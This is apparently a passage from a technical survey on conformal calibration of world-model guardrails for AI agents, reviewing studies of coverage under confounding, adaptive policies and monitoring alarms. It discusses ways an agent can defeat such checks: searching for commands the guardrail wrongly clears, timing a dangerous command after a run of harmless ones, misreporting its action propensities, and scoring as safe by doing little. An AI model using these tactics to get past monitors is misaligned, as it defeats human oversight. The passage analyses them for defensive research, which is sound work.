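Recording the phone call would solve the problem for the log, but perhaps not for the guardrail, which may have to decide before anyone has checked the backups. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*. Under runtime confounding, the past records contain a common cause of decisions and outcomes that is missing when the prediction has to be made. For example, a hospital's records may contain a detailed medical history, while a doctor at the bedside has only a few measurements.

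The solution is to use the extra information to compute the weights but not to make the prediction. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 proposed deletions ran. The 900 with checked backups led to nine harms, and the 100 without led to 20. Each of the nine harms has a weight of 1/0.9 and each of the 20 has a weight of 10, which makes 210 harms in 2,000 proposals, the correct rate of 10.5%. A guardrail can use this rate without knowing whether the backups are safe. If the new proposals come from a different site, a second factor in the weights adjusts for differences in the features the guardrail sees.

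Barnatchez and colleagues also propose a method that combines the weights with models of the conformity scores. Its coverage error depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the models, so it shrinks quickly if both are reasonably accurate. In simulations with a 90% target, a comparison method that ignored runtime confounding had the wrong coverage at every sample size, and the error grew with the number of missing causes. It covered too much or too little depending on the conformity score. The weighting method and the combined method both reached about 90% coverage, and the combined method's intervals were usually as narrow or narrower.

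On 1,000 partly simulated datasets based on a real trial, the method that ignored the problem had the least accurate coverage and the widest intervals. Simple weighting did well at all sample sizes, while the combined method was slightly off target. The assumptions hold in these datasets. Barnatchez and colleagues state that their five assumptions, including no hidden confounding in the original records, are untestable.

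### Covering the outcome of the chosen action

An agent often has several ways to reach a goal. Suppose it can free disk space by deleting files or by compressing them, and the company has a valid 95% prediction set for the outcome of each. The agent follows the max-min rule of Kiyani and colleagues, which picks the action whose worst predicted outcome is best.

The chosen action's set may then be wrong 10% of the time, even though each set has 95% coverage on its own. The set for deletion could wrongly leave out harm in 5% of situations, and the set for compression could do so in a different 5%. If the other action's set includes harm in those situations, the rule always picks the action whose set is wrong. With ten possible actions, the error rate could reach 50%.

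Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, therefore require coverage of the outcome that follows from the choice:

P( Y(π(X)) ∈ C(X, π(X)) ) ≥ 1 − α,

where π(X) is the action that the max-min rule picks from the sets and C(X, a) is the set for action a. They call this policy-coupled coverage. They prove that if this guarantee is all a decision-maker knows about the outcomes, the max-min rule gives the best worst-case result of any policy. The guarantee is circular, because the sets determine the action and the action determines which outcome they must cover.

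Their procedure breaks the circle in three stages, each with its own part of the log:

1. Fit a model of the outcomes under each action.
2. Use the model to choose a policy, and then leave that policy unchanged.
3. Calibrate on the logged cases in which the past decision happened to match the policy's choice, with weights of one over the propensity. Build the final sets so that the max-min rule still picks the same actions.

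If the company knows the propensities, the guarantee holds for any sample size. The third stage discards every case in which the old policy acted differently. If an agent's policy favors actions the operators rarely took, few cases will remain for calibration, and each will have a large weight.

In simulations with three actions and four outcomes, the method's coverage closely matched its targets. The earlier method by Kiyani and colleagues, which assumes that the action does not affect the outcome, had slightly less coverage than intended, as did a model without calibration, even though that model had more data for fitting. The new method also guaranteed the highest utility on average.

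Zheng and Jin then used a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, two thirds of whom had been randomly chosen to receive an email. The outcome was whether the customer visited the shop's website. Here the earlier method was too cautious, and the new one again guaranteed more utility with coverage close to the target. At strict error rates, the gain came from fewer ambiguous predictions for customers who got no email, and at looser rates from sending more emails.

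The guarantee is still an average over decisions. Zhu and colleagues require coverage for each action separately, but in their setting the outcome does not depend on the action.

### Calibrating while the policy learns

A company could also update its thresholds after every outcome, while its policy keeps changing in response to the predictions. A standard online method widens the prediction sets after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. Over time, this brings coverage close to the target for the actions the company takes.

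*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that coverage can be far worse for actions that rarely run. Coverage here means how often an action's set would have contained the outcome if that action had run in every round. In one simulation, the policy's probability of choosing an action was sometimes only 0.1%, and a nominal 90% set covered only about 42% of that action's potential outcomes. A monitor that tracked only the actions that ran would not have detected this undercoverage.

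The error depends partly on how rarely the agent takes an action and partly on when it takes it. Suppose an agent runs backups mostly on quiet nights, when they cause short outages. A separate threshold for backups would then be right for quiet nights and too low for busy days, however many backups the log contains. Qiao and colleagues prove that this error can persist forever when a method fits each action's threshold to that action's logged scores.

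Their correction again uses the propensity, e. When an action runs and its prediction set misses the outcome, the update counts the miss as 1/e instead of 1. When the action doesn't run, the update counts zero. If the chance of a miss is m, the average count is e × m × (1/e) = m, whatever the propensity. A second version, which they call doubly robust, starts from a model's estimate of the miss rate and uses the 1/e weights only to correct it.

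The table shows the gap between target and actual coverage for the worst action, in percentage points.

| Test | Standard online method | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions with different average outcomes | 25.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 actions, each with a probability of at least 0.5% | 41.8 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Method given wrong propensities | 25.2 | 25.2 | 3.0 |
| Partly simulated data from an online shop | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

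In the shop data, decisions depended little on the circumstances, and weighting made hardly any difference. When the propensities were wrong, weighting alone was useless, so an agent that misreported how it chose its actions could undo the correction.

The coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(T × e_min), where T is the number of rounds and e_min is the lowest propensity. T × e_min is roughly the minimum number of times the rarest action runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Qiao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor unless its prediction sets are often uninformative.

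These methods require every action to have a positive probability in every situation. That is acceptable for recommending clothes, but with a minimum propensity of 0.1%, the server agent would erase the disks in about one in a thousand situations where it could.

### Harm relative to doing nothing

Dalrymple's example requirement limits harm relative to doing nothing, which is a claim about Y(1) and Y(0) together. We can never observe both in the same case, so even a perfect trial with unlimited participants only narrows this harm to a range.

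Suppose a trial finds that 3% of servers lose records if the agent runs a command and 2% lose them if it does not. If every server that would lose records without the command would also lose them with it, the command causes the loss on only the remaining 1%. If instead the command would prevent the loss on all of the 2%, the 3% are different servers, and the command causes the loss on all of them. The probability that the command causes a server to lose records is therefore between 1% and 3%. If a server loses records after the command runs, the probability that the command caused the loss is between one third and 100%.

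*Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (Bodik, 2026) proves more generally that two worlds can produce identical data and still differ in what would have happened to an individual under the other treatment. Bodik suggests assuming a plausible range for the correlation between the two potential outcomes and checking whether the conclusions hold throughout it. In the server example, a correlation of zero gives 2.94%, and 0.5 gives 1.75%. Bodik expects the correlation to be positive in many applications, because the same hidden weaknesses tend to affect both outcomes, but it could be negative for a command that repairs some servers and damages others.

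Features that predict the outcomes can narrow the range without such an assumption. If the company could identify in advance the 2% of servers that would fail anyway, and the command did not save them, it would know that the command harmed exactly 1%. In general, the highest possible probability of relative harm in situation x is

min{ P(harm if the action runs | x), P(no harm if it does not | x) }.

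For rare harms, the second probability is close to one, so the ceiling is the full probability of harm under the action. Proving that an action meets Dalrymple's limit in the worst case is then as hard as proving that its total harm rate is below one in 10,000. The relative standard helps only when doing nothing would probably have led to harm too.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, turn this ceiling into a decision rule. Their guarantee is

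P( the policy treats a person and the treatment harms them relative to no treatment ) ≤ α.

Since nobody can observe relative harm, the method flags treated people with bad outcomes, who might have done well without treatment, and untreated people with good outcomes, who might have done badly with it. The flagged group includes everyone whom the treatment harms or would harm, along with many others. A model ranks people by how favourable treatment looks for them. For a new person, the method counts the flagged calibration cases that rank at least as high, adds one, and divides by one more than the total number of calibration cases. It assigns treatment only if the result is at most α.

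To avoid too many false flags, the method uses treated cases where the probability of harm under treatment is the lower of the two probabilities in the formula, and untreated cases otherwise. For rare harms, it uses only cases in which the action was taken. In a randomized trial, the guarantee holds for any sample size and any model. With observational data, it holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if either the estimated propensities or the outcome models become accurate.

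Jin and Egami applied the method to a trial in which an AI chatbot tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, while a control group had a neutral conversation with it. They counted a belief score below 50 after the conversation as a good outcome. Among 667 test participants, the rate of good outcomes was 27.4% with the treatment and 10.0% without it. Based on these rates alone, the treatment could harm anywhere from zero to 10% of people.

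The researchers used the participants' features to estimate a ceiling of 3.92% if everyone received the treatment, above their target of 2.5%. The version of their policy that maximizes good outcomes treated 605 people, with an estimated ceiling of 2.47% and a good outcome for 25.4% of all participants. The 2.47% estimate has a standard error of 0.94 percentage points, so this test could not confirm that the policy met the target. The assurance comes from the theorem, which applies to an average over trials and new people.

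The denominator again includes people the policy does not treat, so a policy that treats a random 2.5% of people meets the target even if the treatment harms everyone who receives it.

### Actions that no log contains

An AI agent may propose a command that nobody has ever run. Its propensity is zero, so weighting gives an infinite limit, and sensitivity analysis has no executed cases to start from. The company could classify the command more broadly, for example as "a deletion", and calibrate on past deletions. This works only if the new command behaves like the old ones, which is doubtful when the agent invented it because the old ones did not achieve its goal.

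A world model can simulate the command instead. In *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference*, Farzaneh, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) test how much simulated outcomes can help when real ones are scarce. They use a model to generate the outcomes untreated people would have had with a treatment, and add these to the few real outcomes from treated people. Merging the two sets directly would generally invalidate the coverage guarantee, because the simulated outcomes are biased.

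Their method therefore also generates outcomes for the treated people, measures how much the error rate differs from the one based on real outcomes, and subtracts the difference. In their experiments, the corrected intervals were consistently narrower than those based on real outcomes alone. A command that has never run has no real outcomes, so the company cannot calculate the correction.

Calibrating the model on its own simulations would not replace it, because that cannot reveal an error in the simulator, as with the disk sensor. The one-rate model's simulations would match its 0.6% forecast even if the real command caused harm half the time.

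## Tests in which an agent acts on the calibrated predictions

Even a carefully calibrated world model can lose its guarantee as soon as an agent starts to use its predictions, because the agent's choices change which cases arise.

### How acting undermines the calibration

In the running example, a guardrail that uses the one-rate model approves every action. If the agent learns that unusual actions finish its tasks faster and raises their share of its proposals from 1% to 20%, the harm rate rises from 0.6% to about 10%. The threshold does not change, because the calibration data came from the old mix of actions.

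An agent that searches for actions that pass the check does more damage, because the search selects the check's errors. Suppose a guardrail wrongly clears each harmful command with probability 5%, and the agent tries 100 harmful commands. If the errors are independent, the chance that the guardrail clears at least one of them is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

If a guardrail wrongly clears 5% of harmful commands and its errors are independent, five attempts give a 23% chance that at least one harmful command gets through. To keep that chance at 5% over 100 attempts, the guardrail could wrongly clear only about one harmful command in 2,000. If all the errors had a single cause, a guardrail with the 5% error rate would clear either all 100 commands or none, and the chance would stay at 5%. But an agent that found the cause could exploit it every time.

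The agent doesn't need to intend any of this. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) relates the problem to the optimizer's curse, named by Smith and Winkler in 2006. When someone picks the option with the best estimate, that estimate tends to be too favourable, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose 100 commands each have a 5% risk, and the model's estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest estimate will typically be about 2.5%, half the true risk.

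A company can include the search in the calibration by treating a whole episode, with all its retries, as one case, as Yu and colleagues do. The calibration stays valid only while the agent keeps searching the same way, so an agent that learns will gradually invalidate it.

### A long-run average for any sequence

Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability altogether. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a working level, αₜ, and adjust it after every outcome:

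αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the outcome and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working level and widens the next set, while a success narrows it slightly. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every outcome and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which keeps the running total of misses close to its target. After T cases, for any sequence whatever,

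|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a 10% target and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, the average miss rate over T cases is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target, so guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point takes 18,100 cases. The same argument gives a tighter limit on excess misses, which can never number more than 21 above the expected count. They can all come at the start, so the first 23 prediction sets could all miss.

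For rare harms, the method satisfies its guarantee mostly by blocking actions. With a target miss rate of one in 10,000 and the same step size, a single miss at the start pushes the working level so far below zero that about the next 9,800 sets contain every outcome. A guardrail that blocks whenever the set includes harm would then block about 9,800 actions in a row.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. They showed results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, which they chose because a fixed level clearly failed on them, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the variation expected from independent errors at a 10% rate. However, the forecasts did not affect the share prices.

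The theorem also holds if an agent chooses the cases, but it doesn't limit which cases can be misses. After 200 successes in a row, the working level has doubled to 20%, so an agent could carry out a long run of harmless commands and then propose a dangerous one when the sets are narrow. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds how far a later version of the method can deviate from the ideal level over shorter periods, even if the size of the shift is unknown. This bounds short-term coverage only if coverage changes smoothly with the level.

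Tight control of the long-run average also makes prediction sets less accurate when the data have not shifted. Over 10,000 independent cases, perfect 90% sets miss 1,000 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that holds the count much closer to 1,000 must sometimes make its sets too wide or too narrow. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this loss of accuracy appears once the permitted deviation of the average shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of predictions. With a looser limit, a method can match the accuracy of split conformal prediction on independent data, up to a constant factor, and still control its long-run average on any other sequence. Their method uses split conformal prediction except when doing so would break the limit.

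### Bounds that weaken as the shift grows

Barber, Candès and colleagues take another approach in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). They keep the usual guarantee for the next case and subtract a penalty for the shift. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes their result as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is past case i's share of the total weight. The distance dᵢ is the most that the probability of any event could change if case i and the new case swapped places. For exchangeable data every dᵢ is zero, and the ordinary guarantee returns. Angelopoulos and colleagues specify that the user must fix the weights in advance and give no past case more weight than the new one.

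Suppose the company has 999 records, 900 of them from before a change of hardware, and that each old record has a distance of 20 percentage points. With equal weights, coverage could fall by 18 points, from 95% to 77%. Giving each old record a tenth of the weight of a new one reduces the possible loss of coverage to 9.5 points. Dropping the old records removes this possible loss but leaves only 99 records.

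The company has to know or assume the distances, which must be tiny for the harm bound to be small. A distance of 0.1 percentage points in every case could raise an error rate of one in 10,000 to about eleven in 10,000. The penalty also protects little against an agent that changes its behaviour completely. If unusual actions went from 1% of proposals to all of them, the distance would be at least 99 percentage points and the bound would be useless.

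### Reweighting by the agent's own policy

A company may know exactly how its agent's behaviour has changed, because it can read the probability the agent gives to each action. Weighted conformal prediction uses such probabilities to correct for a single change in the mix of cases. An agent that learns from every outcome is harder to correct for, because each action depends on all the earlier ones.

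In 2024, Prinster and three colleagues showed how, in principle, to give the next prediction set the requested coverage even when the agent chose the data. Their method treats the order of all the cases, including the new one, as unknown and weights each case by the probability that it came last, given the agent's policies. The exact calculation runs over every possible order, and 20 cases have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so practical versions use approximations.

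This guarantee applies to a policy the company has already chosen. If the company instead compares the prediction sets of several policies and deploys the one that looks safest, its choice depends on the calibration data, and the weights do not correct for that dependence.

### A wrapped posterior that chooses its own data

Bayesian optimization searches for the input with the best result, such as the molecule that binds most strongly to a receptor, when every test is expensive. A Bayesian model predicts the results of untested inputs, and the algorithm tests the most promising one and adds the result to the model's data. The search therefore tends to move towards inputs unlike those already in the data.

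*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) puts a conformal wrapper inside this loop. For each possible test, the algorithm computes a conformal Bayes set of results, using weights that account for the shift. It then rebuilds the model's forecast, spreading a probability of 1 − α equally over results inside the set and dividing the rest among results outside it in the model's original proportions. It uses the rebuilt forecast to decide what to test. Datta and colleagues' objection about incoherent beliefs applies most strongly to this use of conformal sets.

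The method is also circular, because the weights depend on where the search will go next, which depends on the weights. Stanton and colleagues alternate between estimating the two, using a classifier trained to distinguish proposed inputs from past ones.

The researchers ran 25 trials on each of two artificial functions with 20 inputs, starting from data in one corner of the space. The intended error rate fell from 12.5% with 64 results to 10% with 100. The ordinary Bayesian sets had reasonable coverage on a random sample of held-out data, but their coverage varied greatly on the inputs that the algorithm chose to test. The conformally calibrated sets stayed close to the intended coverage on both, and searches using them found about equally good inputs in the same number of tests as searches using the ordinary sets. A company that checked its guardrail only on a random sample of past commands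 could likewise overestimate how reliable the guardrail is on the commands an agent chooses.

In two other tests, the wrapped model wrongly assumed that the noise was the same everywhere. It still found better solutions in fewer trials than two methods designed for varying noise.

Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage theorem they use does not apply to data the optimizer collected itself, because these are not independent draws. The good coverage on the inputs the optimizer chose has therefore been shown by experiment but not proved.

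### Conformal Policy Control

Suppose the company has an agent whose harm rate it accepts and has trained a bolder one to replace it. Prinster and colleagues' method determines how far the company can move from the old policy, π₀, towards the new one, π. A number β limits the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to an action:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), β × π₀(a | x) ).

A very small β gives back the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

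In the running example, suppose that 1% of the actions the old agent proposes are unusual, compared with 50% for the new agent, and that no other guardrail is in place. Lowering β from 2 to about 0.92 reduces the share of unusual actions in the mixture from 3.8% to 1.8% and the harm rate from 2.0% to 1%.

The company doesn't know these harm rates, so it estimates them from the old agent's record:

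1. Choose a target α for the average loss, and start with a very small β.
2. Weight each recorded loss by how much likelier π_β is to take that action than the policies that produced the record.
3. Add an imaginary new case with the maximum loss, B, and the largest weight it could have.
4. If the weighted average is at most α, raise β and repeat. Otherwise stop, and use the last value that passed.

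To act, the agent draws an action from the new policy and keeps it with probability β × π₀/π, or with certainty if that product is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β at 0.92, it would keep every routine action and about 1.8% of the unusual ones.

Choosing β is part of the calibration, so the theorem covers the policy that the company actually deploys. Its expected loss is at most

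α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the average proportion by which the chosen β would change if one calibration case replaced another. For a yes-or-no harm, B is 1. If ε is 1%, a 1% target guarantees a harm rate of about 2%. A target of one in 10,000 guarantees only about 1%, a hundred times too much, so small harm bounds need an extremely stable β. The theorem also assumes exact weights, whereas Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples.

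In three experiments, an algorithm acted under this control:

| Task | Target for violations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which data to learn from, on three datasets | 20% | Violations within the target; prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the uncontrolled policy |
| Searching for the maximum of a function with forbidden regions | 40% | Violations well below the target; the uncontrolled search exceeded it |
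| Improving artificial sequences that imitate proteins | Several levels | Infeasible sequences under control; above 80% without the method |

In the sequence task, targets above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model tried fewer infeasible ones. A violation in these tests meant only a wasted or noisy measurement, and the targets were far looser than any limit for serious harm.

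The method deliberately lets the rate of harm rise to the target. In the running example, the old agent caused harm 0.6% of the time, and the controlled agent does so 1% of the time. Prinster and colleagues state that their guarantee, like the others, holds on average. They also assume that the old policy meets the target, that the situations the agent faces do not change, and that the policies' probabilities can be computed. For a language model that reasons before it acts, computing them exactly is infeasible, because the probability of a command is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it.

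A command that the old agent would never have run has probability zero under π₀, so the controlled agent never runs it either.

### Alarms when calibration fails

Prinster and colleagues recommend using conformal martingales to detect changes in the situations. A conformal martingale bets play money against exchangeability. When each outcome arrives, the martingale ranks the outcome's score among the earlier ones. As long as the cases are exchangeable, a new score is in the worst 5% of ranks 5% of the time, whatever happened before.

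Suppose the monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 5 whenever a score is in the worst 5%, and by 15/19 otherwise. If there is no shift, the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 15/19 = 1. Ville's inequality, which also underlies Bengio and colleagues' second harm bound, then implies that the chance of the capital ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. An alarm at 100 is therefore good evidence of a shift.

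If a shift raises the share of bad scores to 25% from the start, the capital typically reaches 100 after about 20 actions. If the shift comes after 100 normal actions, the monitor has already lost most of its capital and takes about 85 more actions to reach 100. Holding back part of the capital for later bets can shorten this delay.

A shift takes much longer to detect when the harm is rare. If the harm rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, even the best bet would typically need about 3,300 actions, including about three harms, to detect the change. Alarms are more useful for outcomes that are common and quick to observe, such as the length of an outage.

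### Guardrails that predict what an agent's action will do

Researchers have begun to build guardrails roughly like the one in the server example, with a language model as the world model. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that operate computers. The world model predicts the short-term and long-term consequences of each candidate action and lists the safety rules the action would break. A formula turns the list into a risk score, and the guardrail rejects actions that score above a predefined threshold. If it rejects every candidate, the agent gets advice and proposes new ones, up to a maximum number of attempts, so the process is also a search for actions that pass the check. *SafePred* reports a safety performance of more than 97.6% on its benchmarks.

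In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this approach in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Four language models acted as agents in digital workflows and simulated household tasks. The models worked without predictions, with predictions they could request, or with a guardrail that checked their actions and could block them. In the table, the digital score measures, from 0 to 100, how well the agent kept to its permitted tools, files and flows of information. The household figure is the share of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

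| Agent | Digital: none | Digital: optional | Digital: enforced | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

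Enforcement improved the digital score for all four agents, but it helped only Gemini in the household tasks. Enforcement also lowered the digital task-completion score by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT, and used about six times as many tokens as working without predictions. Optional predictions had mixed effects. In digital tasks, agents that asked for a prediction usually changed their next action, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%.

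Zhao and colleagues tested how reliable the predictions were by having seven models forecast the risk of recorded actions up to six steps ahead. Because most actions were safe, overall accuracy was often fairly high even when a model missed many risky ones. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions after the first step.

The researchers also altered the predictions. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text but kept the verdicts, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Both of Gemini's scores fell. When they reversed the verdicts, Qwen's safety score was 90.1, but its completion score was only 13.7. An agent can score well on safety by doing almost nothing, so the safety score alone is a poor measure of a guardrail.

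Replacing the world model's forecasts with real trials in a copy of the environment left Qwen's safety score about the same, at 84.7, because an action that is harmless by itself can still lead to a violation later.

In one household case, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulation did not allow this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail let the action through. The safety check then failed.

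Zhao and colleagues tested these guardrails without a conformal guarantee. *CORA*, the guardrail for phone agents, shows that a company could calibrate such a guardrail's threshold on recorded outcomes. But if the company's calibration data contained only first attempts, the guarantee would not cover the second attempt at pouring.

None of these systems applies conformal calibration to a posterior like a scientist AI's and then lets an agent act on the result. The guardrail in the exploding-bandit experiment used a Bayesian posterior without conformal calibration. Stanton and colleagues' optimizer comes closest, but its posterior covers only a few measurable quantities, whereas a scientist AI would have to weigh causal explanations of the world, including claims that nobody can check.
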